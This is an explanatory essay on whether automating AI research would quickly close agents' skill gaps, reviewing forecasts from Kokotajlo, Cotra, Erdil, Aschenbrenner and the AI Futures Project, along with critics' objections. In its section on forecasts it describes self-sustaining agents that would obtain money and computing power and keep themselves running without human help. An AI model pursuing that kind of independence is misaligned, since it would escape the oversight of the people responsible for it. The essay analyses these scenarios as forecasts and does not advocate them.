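# Whether automated AI research would quickly close the remaining skill gaps of AI agents

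## The claim, and the skills it is about

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. AI companies already give much of this work to agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a code editor, a browser or a terminal to pursue a goal over many steps. Agents can write working code and run experiments, but they lack some of a capable human worker's other skills, or have them only unreliably. Some forecasters who expect very capable AI within a few years think these skill gaps need no separate solutions. They think agents only have to become competent research engineers, because AI research would then move fast enough to close the remaining gaps. Critics think the gaps would have to close before research could speed up that much.

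### Agents and their uneven abilities

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish an agent from a model by whether the model runs in a loop. A language model that answers one prompt is only a model. It becomes part of an agent when the software around it, which engineers call the harness, passes back the result of each action, stores notes, and lets the model pick the next action until a stopping condition is met. Some weaknesses are in the model and may take new training to remove, while others are in the harness, which an engineer or the agent can edit directly.

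Agents' abilities do not rise evenly. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "jaggedness" for this pattern, in which a model performs like an expert on many hard tasks but fails at others that most people find simple. Part of the explanation is that some tasks are verifiable, meaning that a program can easily score the result, and developers can use that score as a reward signal in training. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary of expert interviews by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), links this to AI's strength in mathematics and coding. Developers get no such signal from a strategic decision whose effects appear a year later, mixed with the effects of everything else.

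### The skill gaps

Seven gaps come up repeatedly in this debate, and the boundaries between them are rough.

Research judgment, which many researchers call research taste, is the ability to choose which questions and experiments are worth the effort, and to know when to drop one. Chen and colleagues divide it into verification, which means telling from a result whether an idea was good, and the earlier step of choosing which ideas to test. Better checkers don't help with that earlier step. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases outperforming human experts. This took some judgment, but the systems were given the two ideas, and a benchmark could show which was better.

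Long-horizon coherence means keeping track of a goal, a plan and past results over days or weeks of work. The usual measure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It rates tasks by the time a skilled person needs for them, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. One complaint about such measures, reported in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), is that fine-tuning a small, old language model is very different from coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code and with no clear criterion of success. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from usage data at OpenAI and Google that the tasks agents do in real work are much shorter than extrapolated benchmarks imply. More memory may not help much. One researcher told Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, that a model's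 ability to take in a longer text is separate from its ability to use it.

Small mistakes also add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot undo its mistakes, finishes a hundred-step task without error only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). Agents therefore need error recovery, the ability to notice and fix their mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite the finding that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and they observe that almost every new system now ties its self-criticism to an external signal, such as the result of running the code. In research, an unnoticed error not only wastes time but also makes results hard to interpret. Another of Owen's interviewees imagined asking an agent to implement a method from a paper and hearing back that it had failed. The researcher would then have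 to decide whether the method was bad or the agent had made a mistake.

A new employee learns on the job what the team has already tried and how things really work there. Agents do this poorly because a model's weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay the same afterwards, so whatever the agent learns has to fit into its notes or its context window, the text it can process at one time. Some of the experts AISI interviewed thought AI able to do most cognitive work would be impossible without continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after release. Chen and colleagues use the term "scientific amnesia" for the same weakness in research agents, whose behaviour improves from one campaign to the next without building up knowledge of method.

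Computer use means operating ordinary software through the screen, with clicks and keystrokes, as a person does. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that summarises an argument from Epoch AI, lists computer use, long-term planning and research taste as skills that AI will acquire later than abstract reasoning.

Dealing with people covers negotiating, asking the right colleague, and noticing when a customer is taking advantage. AISI's evidence on this skill comes from field trials. Anthropic put one of its Claude models in charge of a vending machine, which made no profit. In the AI Village project, teams of agents given open assignments, such as raising money for charity, also ran into surprising limits. Companies have since replaced the models in those trials, so the trials are better as illustrations of the gap than as measures of its present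 size.

The last gap is in physical work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about why humanoid robots are of so little use today. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, blames the hardware: robot hands fall far short of human touch and precision, and the robots wear out and cost too much to repair. Cotra, a researcher at METR, suspects that poor AI holds robots back more than poor hardware does. If she is right, better AI would close much of the gap, but if Lee is right, progress depends on how quickly robots can be manufactured and repaired. Lee allows ten to twenty years to get from a prototype that matches a person to 100 million affordable robots.

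### What AI research consists of

Economists who study automation often start from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its entry for research scientists in computing is too vague to show which parts of AI research an agent can do, so Epoch AI compiled its own list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses these categories as the six phases of AI research.

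Research engineering is the implementation side of that work: writing code, running and monitoring experiments, and fixing faults. Epoch AI does not say which tasks count as research engineering, but the definition makes it fairly clear which phases do.

| Phase | What it covers | Research engineering? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide | Choosing directions: what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | No |
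| Design | Designing approaches: research ideas and engineering specifications | Only the specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets | Yes |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Yes |
| Analyse | Results of experiments, behaviour of models, outside work | Only the tracing of faults |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | No |

The Run phase includes monitoring a training run and restoring it when something goes wrong, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the systems that serve users stable. The Build phase can be slow. One of Owen's interviewees had spent at least a month writing variants of sparse attention, a version of a standard language model component that needs less computation.

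Owen spoke to eight AI researchers, and their accounts explain much of the claim's appeal. Choosing a hypothesis and planning the project were vital but seemed to take little time. Coding and debugging took far longer, even for senior people, and all eight expected engineering to drive any automation over the following five years. The sample is small and dates from 2024. Still, if Build and Run take up most of the hours, agents that are good at those two phases would save most of the time.

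But agents' skills are uneven even within research engineering. In OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models. The phases also describe how people do research. Epoch AI concedes that agents may never need to write a memo for their colleagues, and that AI progress could come in ways that look nothing like a present-day laboratory.

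### The claim in four premises

1. Agents become competent research engineers.
2. This speeds up AI research greatly.
3. The skill gaps that remain are of a kind that more AI research can repair.
4. The repair takes months or a few years, not decades.

The argument needs all four, and each is looser than it looks.

The word "competent" in premise 1 is vague. Epoch AI rates every task on its list from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates it. At 3, AI does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. A forecaster who means 4 can expect premise 1 to come true sooner than one who means 5, but with less acceleration as a result. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research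 tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is substantial progress towards the weaker reading of premise 1.

Premise 2 is about uplift, the number of times faster that research goes with AI help than without it. Bottlenecks, the parts of the work that do not speed up, limit uplift. One of Owen's interviewees thought 60% of their working time would be taken over by agents that can implement well-defined experiments. If those hours fell to zero and the other 40% stayed the same, research would go at most 2.5 times as fast (1 divided by 0.4). Going faster would require agents to work on the Decide, Design and Analyse phases, or faster engineering to change how people work, for instance by letting them test ideas they would once have skipped. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and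 names computing power as a further limit.

The case for premise 3 starts from the fact that software research has removed weaknesses in AI before. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts as software everything that improves AI apart from the hardware: model architectures, training methods, data, and the scaffolding that turns a model into an agent. Early language models only imitated internet text, and training on human feedback made them into usable assistants. It is much less clear whether the same approach would work for research judgment, where nobody has an easily computed score to train on, and by Lee's account of robot hands, it could not close most of the physical gap.

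Premise 4 usually rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. People use the term for different things. OpenAI's November report defines it as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems", a standard that today's coding agents may already meet. Chen and colleagues reserve it for a system that changes the criteria of improvement as well as itself, and nearly all the work they surveyed falls short of that. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

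The best-known support for the speed in premise 4 is Forethought's analysis. Forethought concludes that the first systems to automate AI research fully could produce far more advanced ones within months, even on a fixed stock of chips, although scarce computing power for experiments and long training runs would slow them down. But the analysis starts from systems that can replace any remote worker in AI research, which takes considerably more skill than matching a competent research engineer. Anyone who relies on this result for premise 4 still has to explain how agents would get from the level of a competent research engineer to that starting point.

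The circularity objection is that AI research itself requires deciding what to try, keeping a project on course for weeks and recognising a botched experiment, so agents without these skills cannot speed it up enough to acquire them. If agents can speed it up that much, they already have the skills, and the claim assumes that the gaps are already closed.

### What the claim changes in a forecast

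Much of the interest in the claim comes from forecasts of self-sustaining agents, which could obtain money and computing power and keep themselves running without human help. This requires less than what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, which would have to run the mines, power plants and chip factories with no people left. A self-sustaining agent can rent servers from a company that people operate, so it needs little physical skill. It does need most of the other skills, because it has to win and keep customers, use websites designed for people, notice server failures at any hour, and still be following a sensible plan a month later.

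A forecaster who accepts the claim has to estimate only when ordinary progress will produce the research skills, since the rest of these abilities follow within the repair time of premise 4. Without the claim, the forecaster has to estimate a date for each ability, and self-sustaining agents arrive only when the last one does. A gap that would take ten years to close at the present pace of research would take two if research went five times as fast, provided that research can close it. If the claim is right, a long list of things that agents cannot do is therefore poor evidence that self-sustaining agents are far off.

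How much time automated AI research would save in closing the remaining skill gaps depends on which of those skills the research itself requires. If it requires only coding and debugging, a forecaster can nearly ignore the list of gaps. If it also requires research judgment and long-horizon coherence, ordinary progress has to supply both first, and automation would speed up only the remaining skills, such as dealing with customers.

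## How short-timeline forecasters argue from research engineering to everything else

The people who make this argument describe a sequence of AI systems, each of which speeds up the research that produces the next. They rarely state their premises, so a reader has to infer them from the steps between systems.

### The 2023 dialogue

*AI Timelines*, a three-hour written dialogue from November 2023 between Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues, contains an early version of this argument and a critic's replies. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Ege Erdil at Epoch AI. Kokotajlo later started the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Their median estimates of the time until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs were 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil.

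Kokotajlo's estimate was short mainly because he expected AI to speed up AI research. Coding assistants were already helping engineers a little. He expected that every researcher at an AI company would next have a team of virtual engineers that worked ten times as fast as people but sometimes made stupid mistakes. Later, perhaps a million agents would do the research in parallel while humans watched the results improve. The middle phase matters most here because its research scientists are still human. GPT-4 could already code fairly well, and he thought it was much less than ten years away from a remote engineer who thinks at ten times human speed.

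Oliver Habryka, the moderator, asked why more engineers would help if progress came mostly from computing power. Kokotajlo thought better algorithms accounted for about half of progress, and that OpenAI's algorithmic research could go something like ten times as fast with such engineers, though they would not make chips arrive sooner. This was a guess, but he was on a team doing that research at the time.

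Cotra accepted the argument from research engineering to other skills, but she expected the first engineer-like systems to need a period of integration before they produced anything close to a tenfold speed-up. She had moved towards Kokotajlo's view on the main point. She had once thought that AI would need a lot of training on long tasks, mostly so that it could learn very new things as efficiently as people do. She now thought this ability mattered less if the aim was only to speed up machine-learning research. She wondered whether she should simply forecast the date of a system that could replace research engineers, "because after that point progress is very fast".

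Cotra expected AI to remain poor at transfer, the ability to carry skill into an unfamiliar domain. Humans have this ability, and a brain that evolved for hunting on the savannah can also run a company. An AI engineer, in her description, would have instincts for coding because training had put them there, much as a grizzly bear has instincts for catching salmon. She thought this would be enough to speed up research but might leave "a bunch of awkward gaps", so she found Erdil's slower world plausible.

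In Erdil's median scenario, AI companies earn large revenues within ten years and engineers benefit from AI more than most workers, but AI does not automate everything an engineer does. It might lose coherence over long chains of thought, fail to debug complicated code that runs too slowly, or have poor intuitions about which research directions are promising. Kokotajlo replied that current systems did have all these deficiencies, but that they would shrink rapidly over the next few years and were not strong blockers anyway, because AI without research taste could still do the engineering. Only the last point concerns the step from research engineering to other skills, because if the deficiencies shrink rapidly under ordinary progress, automated research isn't needed to explain why they disappear.

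Kokotajlo sketched a fast scenario, and each of the three gave a probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 if the scenario came true up to a given stage.

| Stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a larger model that can also use a screen | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
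| Early 2025: a larger model again, in a better harness | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: agents steadily learn new tasks, and AI researchers are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does basically all the research at its company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% surprised Cotra, who had expected him to think that an AI could do machine-learning research without being able to do everything else. He explained that he had taken the last stage to mean an AI running the whole laboratory, which he could hardly imagine without AGI. If the AI could automate the research but not the laboratory's other jobs, he would raise his estimate only slightly or not at all. Erdil would therefore see full automation of research mostly as evidence that the general skills had already arrived, while Kokotajlo and Cotra thought that such automation could come before those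 skills and help produce them.

In a later review of the dialogue, Cotra wrote that her timelines had shortened substantially because agents had improved at tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as she expected. Erdil cut his median from 40 years to 30, but added that coherence over long contexts and agency had improved at about the rate he expected. He and Kokotajlo also worked out a possible bet. Kokotajlo, a philosopher by training, has ideas for machine-learning experiments but does not code. He expected that within four years AI would probably build and run most of these experiments for him, while he still designed them and interpreted the results. Erdil thought this would probably take more than fifteen years. Given what coding agents could do by late 2026, Kokotajlo looks likely to be right, but that would support premise 1 and be little evidence about the other three.

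### "Just AI research"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in 2024 in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research," he wrote in reply to people who cite robotics or laboratory biology as evidence that AI will take a long time to transform anything. He argues that AI researchers do all their work on a computer, where they read papers, think of a question, implement an experiment, interpret the result and start again. He adds that some of the field's biggest advances were simple, such as adding a normalisation step, adding a layer's input back to its output, and fixing a bug in earlier work on how models improve with scale.

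He then estimates how much research labor AI could supply. Tens of millions of chips at about a dollar an hour each, and 33,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per dollar, would produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that is the output of about 200 million people, or 100 million if half the chips run experiments instead. Because limited computing power for those experiments would waste much of this effort, he assumes that a million times more research effort would make algorithmic progress only ten times as fast, which would fit a decade of progress into a year.

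But Aschenbrenner models these 100 million workers on Alec Radford, a researcher behind many of OpenAI's most important advances, rather than on research engineers. He warns readers against picturing junior software interns, which he expects to arrive earlier. Most of the chapter is therefore about what happens once agents already have excellent research judgment, so it supports premise 2 less than it seems to.

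Aschenbrenner thinks AI could learn research judgment faster than people do, by reading every paper and every past result and by training to predict the outcomes of millions of experiments. An intern at a leading AI company told him that their supervisor kept rejecting the experiments they suggested because the results were predictable. The supervisor had learned to predict them from years of trying things. Aschenbrenner's argument is good for the skill of choosing between proposed experiments, which is at least partly verifiable because a program can check a prediction about an experiment. It is weaker for the skill of proposing them.

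He also expects a long tail of research skills that resist automation, and gives a slower path that allows for it:

- In 2026 or 2027, something close to an automated engineer, with blind spots elsewhere, speeds up work by 1.5 to 2 times.
- In 2027 or 2028, systems close to automated researchers do more than 90% of the work. Progress goes at least three times as fast, and this quickly takes care of the rest.
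- In 2028 or 2029, progress goes ten or more times as fast and leads to superintelligence.

On these figures, the extra speedup of 1.5 to 2 times from research engineering would shorten the wait for research judgment only a little. Aschenbrenner relies mainly on the present pace of progress. He expects another generation of models, or the removal of some obvious limitation, to close the remaining gap.

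He says much less about the remaining gaps. He thinks the first AGIs may have limitations that stop them from doing work in some fields outside AI research, and that "automated AI research will quickly solve these". He gives a specific reason only for robots. For negotiation, learning on the job or running a business, he offers only a general expectation that a very large number of very good researchers would solve such problems. He says robot hardware is nearly good enough but a large dataset of robot actions is missing, which makes robotics a machine-learning problem that automated researchers can work on. He allows a few years of delay for this and for producing the robots. Lee's view that robot hands fall far short of human ones contradicts the claim about hardware.

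### Each weakness as its own research problem

In the forum thread *What are the strongest arguments for very short timelines*, the person asking had found parts of *Situational Awareness* somewhat convincing, but even those parts mostly listed things that developers could still try. One commenter offered a more structured argument called "benchmarks + gaps". Its endpoint is AI that speeds up algorithmic progress about fivefold, which the commenter treats as roughly the automation of research engineering. A forecaster estimates when agents will max out a good benchmark for research engineering, lists the abilities they would still lack, and estimates how long each will take to develop.

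Another forum commenter applied the same idea to AI's weaknesses in general. They argued that AI was already general for most purposes, despite some dramatic failures, so instead of asking when AGI would arrive, people should ask what research each remaining weakness requires and how long it will take. The commenter also thought that published computer science and neuroscience contained many promising ideas that nobody had followed up, and that automated researchers could test them with few resources. Another participant objected that AI researchers already easily find uses for all the computing power they get.

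In *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Jurkovic used the structured version to make numerical estimates for the superhuman coder, an AI that does any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and cheaper. They started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that programs can score and that people had worked on for up to eight hours. They then estimated how many months it would take, at the 2024 pace of AI progress, to close the gaps remaining between RE-Bench and the superhuman coder. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch also gave estimates.

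| Gap after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of half a million lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague description, without tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The exact projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Much lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
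| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months, but the median of each total would be somewhat higher because the uncertainties are skewed. The forecasters disagree mainly about the gaps with the least data. FutureSearch allowed three times as long as Lifland for agents to learn to work without tests, and nearly three times as long for any gaps missing from the list.

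This format makes the argument much easier to check, since we can test whether an agent can work in a codebase of half a million lines. But the table lists only obstacles to coding. It omits research taste because the definition of the superhuman coder excludes having ideas and setting priorities. Lifland and Jurkovic still expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the taste of a median researcher at a leading AI company, but nothing in the table supports that expectation.

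### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes a fictional company called OpenBrain that automates its own research. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the reasoning for the part of the scenario after coding is automated. It assumes the scenario's date of March 2027 for a superhuman coder, holds training compute fixed, and estimates how long the remaining steps would take. Lifland's own overall median for the superhuman coder at the time was later, though, at 2030.

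For each step, they estimate how long human researchers would need without AI help and how much AI speeds up AI software research. They call this speedup the progress multiplier. With a multiplier of 5, a week of work with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it.

| Milestone | What it can do | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Forecast time to the next milestone |
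| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | The coding of the best engineer, 30 times as fast, with 30 agents per human researcher | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the work of the best researcher, at the same speed and in the same numbers | 25 | 19 years | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Research far beyond the best human | 250 | 95 years | 2 months |
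| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than the best human | 2,000 | | |

The multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder is the most direct argument for premise 2 in any of these texts. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide research into choosing experiments and implementing them, and the superhuman coder only takes over implementing. Writing code becomes about a hundred times faster, but research as a whole speeds up much less, because people still wait for experiments to run and discuss what to do next. The speedup comes from better use of the company's chips. The code for the next experiment is ready as soon as the last one ends, so the company can give all its chips to its most valuable project, and they estimate that this alone makes research 1.5 to 3 times as fast. Running smaller experiments contributes a factor of 1.2 to 2, and so does catching bugs before a run or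 stopping a failed run early. Testing more variables at once contributes a factor of up to 1.5. They lower the total slightly because agents that are copies of one another share blind spots. The product is 5.8, which they round down to 5. Every factor is a guess, but each concerns something research engineers really do, and human scientists still direct the research.

To go from coder to researcher, agents have to acquire research judgment. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher or nearly so, perhaps because great engineers and great scientists share habits of planning and noticing when they are stuck, and differ only in what they know. They give a 25% chance that the missing skills need new training tasks that take no more computing power than the coder's, which human engineers could build in about two years. They put 30%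 on such tasks needing much more computing power, for instance because whole teams of agents have to carry out long projects, which would take about five years. In the remaining 30%, researchers need a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from little data or without a clear score. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow about five years for that too, because AI research has taken years rather than decades to overcome similar barriers.

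Their examples of new training tasks are replicating a paper, predicting the result of an experiment before it runs, and predicting the most promising research of the past six months with a model whose training data stops before then. They concede that research tasks are hard to score reliably and that this "could be a huge conceptual blocker". They reply that some coding tasks have the same problem, such as writing clean code that does what a scientist had in mind, and that a company with a superhuman coder must already have solved it for those tasks. This is consistent with Lifland and Jurkovic's definition, which requires the superhuman coder to work from a vague description without tests. But an engineer usually finds out within days whether the code does what the scientist wanted, and it can take far longer to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing.

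Four years of human work would take nearly ten months at a constant multiplier of 5. In the simulation it takes about four months, partly because the multiplier climbs from 5 towards 25 during the step. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore assume that a half-finished AI researcher already provides part of the finished researcher's speed-up. If agents' research taste stayed poor until some late advance, this step would take longer than they forecast.

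For the researcher's multiplier of 25, the forecasters tried three methods. Adding up individual speed-ups, as they had for the coder, gave 417, which they rejected as too high. The other two methods used surveys and gave 26 and 24. One survey estimate starts from researchers who work 30 times as fast with the same chips, and so have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of their own time. The forecasters extrapolated from two informal polls, with 185 and 6 respondents, that this would cut each researcher to about 22% of full speed, leaving a speed-up of about 7. Having 30 times as many researchers triples that, and making all of them as good as the best multiplies it by 2.5, a figure that came from 8 friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Lack of diversity among the researchers roughly halves the result. Both survey estimates include the same factor of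 2.5, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

After that, the argument rests on how abilities vary among human researchers. On a logarithmic scale, the superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one at an AI company. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that each doubling of cumulative research raises AI's research ability by a fixed proportion. If it takes 10 years of human work to automate the median researcher and 5 more to reach the best, the second step increases total research by half. Two more increases of half take the total from 15 years to almost 34, which is where the 19 years come from. Their survey respondents thought that research taste alone made a company of the best researchers 3.25 times as productive as a company of median ones. Two such jumps multiply progress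 by about 10, from 25 to 250.

Only the last step, from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence, is about skills outside AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland split it into two parts: surpassing the best people in a whole field rather than at one company, and doing so at every cognitive task. They put the second part at about half the size of the previous jump, because they think many skills of an extremely good AI researcher will transfer to other fields, especially with training tasks that teach general skills. They estimate that the step would take 95 years of human-only work, or about two months at 250 to 2,000 times human speed. Their 80% range for the human-only time is 2.4 to a million years, and their range for the date of superintelligence is June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

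Short-timeline forecasters expect AI to automate AI research early because companies have strong incentives to do it, data is easy to get, and the work is purely cognitive. They give these reasons in reply to the objection that AI may automate other work first because AI research needs such a broad set of abilities. They agree that it needs broad abilities and that these would transfer to other work.

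### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, in its *AI Futures Model*, replaced these separate forecasts with a single model that has three stages.

1. Automating coding. Agents take over more and more of the coding, and this speeds up the research that improves the next agents. The stage ends with the automated coder, when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI for coding.
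2. Automating research taste. Faster coding lets a company implement experiments sooner, and better taste means that it learns more from each one. The stage ends when AI has the taste of the best human researchers.
3. The feedback loop. AI now does all the research, and each improvement in its taste helps it to find the next.

The model represents taste as a quantity on a scale set by differences between human researchers, and taste rises as AI systems become more capable overall. The length of the second stage depends on how much the automated coder speeds up research, how much taste it has when it arrives, and how quickly taste rises with further progress. This treatment is cleaner than the four cases of 2025, but it leaves less room for the possibility, to which Kokotajlo and Lifland had given 30%, that research judgment needs a separate scientific advance. The modeller could represent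 that need with a slow enough rise in taste, but has little data for choosing the rate.

The new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. The AI Futures Project attributes much of the change to lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. Agents would close Lifland's 43 months of gaps in about 21 months if half-competent agents doubled the average speed of progress, but in about 35 months if they made it only 1.2 times as fast. The forecasters had been relying on a smaller version of the claim for the period before agents are competent engineers, and they now rely on it less.

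Since a further change in August 2026, software gains take effect in the forecasting model only after a training run has used them. Kokotajlo and Lifland had previously written that companies could apply better algorithms to new AI systems almost immediately. Aschenbrenner had already noted that a large training run takes months, though he suggested that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to finish one in days. The delay hardly matters for faults in an agent's harness, but fixing a weakness in the AI model itself may have to wait for the next training run, even if automated researchers have already worked out the solution.

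### Which premises the texts argue for

The four premises are that (1) AI agents will become competent research engineers, (2) this will make AI research much faster, (3) research can close the agents' remaining skill gaps, and (4) it will close them quickly.

| Text | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Premise 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo in the 2023 dialogue | Argues briefly, from GPT-4's coding | Argues, from his own work at OpenAI | Assumes | Assumes |
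| Aschenbrenner | Argues, by extrapolating trends | Argues mainly for agents that already have judgment | Argues for research judgment and robots, assumes for the rest | Argues for algorithms in general, not for particular skills |
| *Timelines Forecast* | Argues in detail | Assumes modest speed-ups along the way | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| *Takeoff Forecast* | Assumes, as its starting point | Argues in detail | Argues for research judgment, relies on transfer for the rest | Calculates, from survey answers and guesses |
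| AI Futures Model | Models | Models, with smaller early speed-ups | Models for research taste | Models |

*Takeoff Forecast* relies on transfer much more than the 2023 dialogue did. Cotra thought that companies could automate research engineering without it, by training AI narrowly for the job. That makes premise 1 easier to believe but premise 3 harder, because little of a narrow AI's coding skill would carry over to negotiating or running a business, and automated research would have to close those gaps one at a time. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast only two months between automating research and automating every other cognitive task, partly because they expect much of the skill to carry over.

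## Does automating research already require the missing skills?

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect an excellent AI researcher's skills to carry over to most other cognitive work. Critics who raise the circularity objection agree that the skills overlap, but they see the overlap as a reason to doubt that automated research would quickly close the remaining skill gaps.

Read literally, the claim isn't circular, because premise 1 mentions only research engineering. But "competent" is ambiguous. If it includes keeping a project on course and spotting a botched result, premise 1 already assumes most of the conclusion. If it means only writing and running code well, premise 1 is easier to defend, but an advocate must then explain why research would go much faster while agents lack the other skills. The argument holds only if both premises are true under the same meaning of "competent".

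### Two versions of the objection

In the strong version of this argument, automating research takes the same judgment and coherence as other hard jobs, so ordinary progress closes the gaps before the feedback loop starts. The loop might then make AI cheaper or far more capable than humans.

In the weak version, agents need only a few of the missing skills before they can speed up research. Lacking those few delays the start of the loop, which then closes the remaining gaps.

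The strong version practically guarantees that AI will be able to do every other job soon after it automates research, since both take the same skills. But it changes the date on which AI automates research, which depends on the last of the required skills to develop and can't be worked out from progress in coding. This is how Erdil could say in the 2023 dialogue that an AI able to run a whole laboratory would make AGI nearly certain, and still expect AGI to be decades away.

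In the weak version, the time saved depends on how long agents take to acquire the skills that research requires. Suppose a gap would take ten years to close at the ordinary pace of research, and agents would acquire those skills after six years. If research then goes ten times as fast, the remaining four years of progress take about five months, and the gap closes after 6.4 years. If the research skills also take ten years, automated research saves no time.

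### How broad a researcher's job is

Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett argue for the strong version in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, rejecting the idea that AI will automate science first and everything else afterwards. They say most of a researcher's tasks depend on agency, coherence over long contexts, and handling images and other media as well as text, so by the time AI can do the whole job, it will be able to do most other jobs too.

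As an example, Erdil and Barnett took 14 of the tasks O\*NET lists for medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six, including only one of the five most important. This is weak evidence about AI research, where nobody handles toxic materials or prepares tissue samples. The labels are also rough, since Erdil and Barnett counted advising physicians as pure reasoning, though agents are known to be weak at dealing with people. Planning and directing studies is the only one of these tasks that carries over well to AI research, and they judged that it needs more than reasoning.

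A month or two later, Erdil (2025) made the point about AI research directly in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. He wrote that real workplaces are messy and full of detail that people overlook when they picture research as writing code and reasoning about results. He therefore expected AI research to be not much easier to automate than remote work in general. He called this and his other arguments against a software-only explosion "not very strong", and gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold within a decade without much growth in computing power. On the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How Close Are We to AGI?*, he said only that he was not sure anyone could automate AI research without also automating much of the remote economy.

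Erdil and Barnett then started Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu to sell AI developers environments for training agents. *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) extended the objection to engineering itself. They wrote that coding agents already beat most engineers on narrow tasks, but that engineers had to supervise them closely. Replacing engineers altogether would take an AI that could handle nearly everything a person does at a computer, so software engineering might be "one of the first, yet also one of the last, white-collar jobs" that AI automates.

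That description has held up well. OpenAI's uneven success rates for agents on different engineering tasks fit a job that AI is taking over piece by piece. But the description concerns the complete job, while the claim under examination requires only that the automated pieces speed up research enough to matter. Erdil and Barnett's best evidence against this claim is that software libraries, and more recently AI coding tools, had already automated much of the programming in research without dramatically accelerating science. This evidence dates from early 2025, when agents could do far less by themselves.

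### Learning as people do

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, doubts the claim for a different reason. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described spending over a hundred hours on small AI tools to tidy transcripts and pick clips. He rated the results five out of ten, but it bothered him more that the models never improved with practice, as his human editors had. A user can only reword the instructions, which Patel compared to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one.

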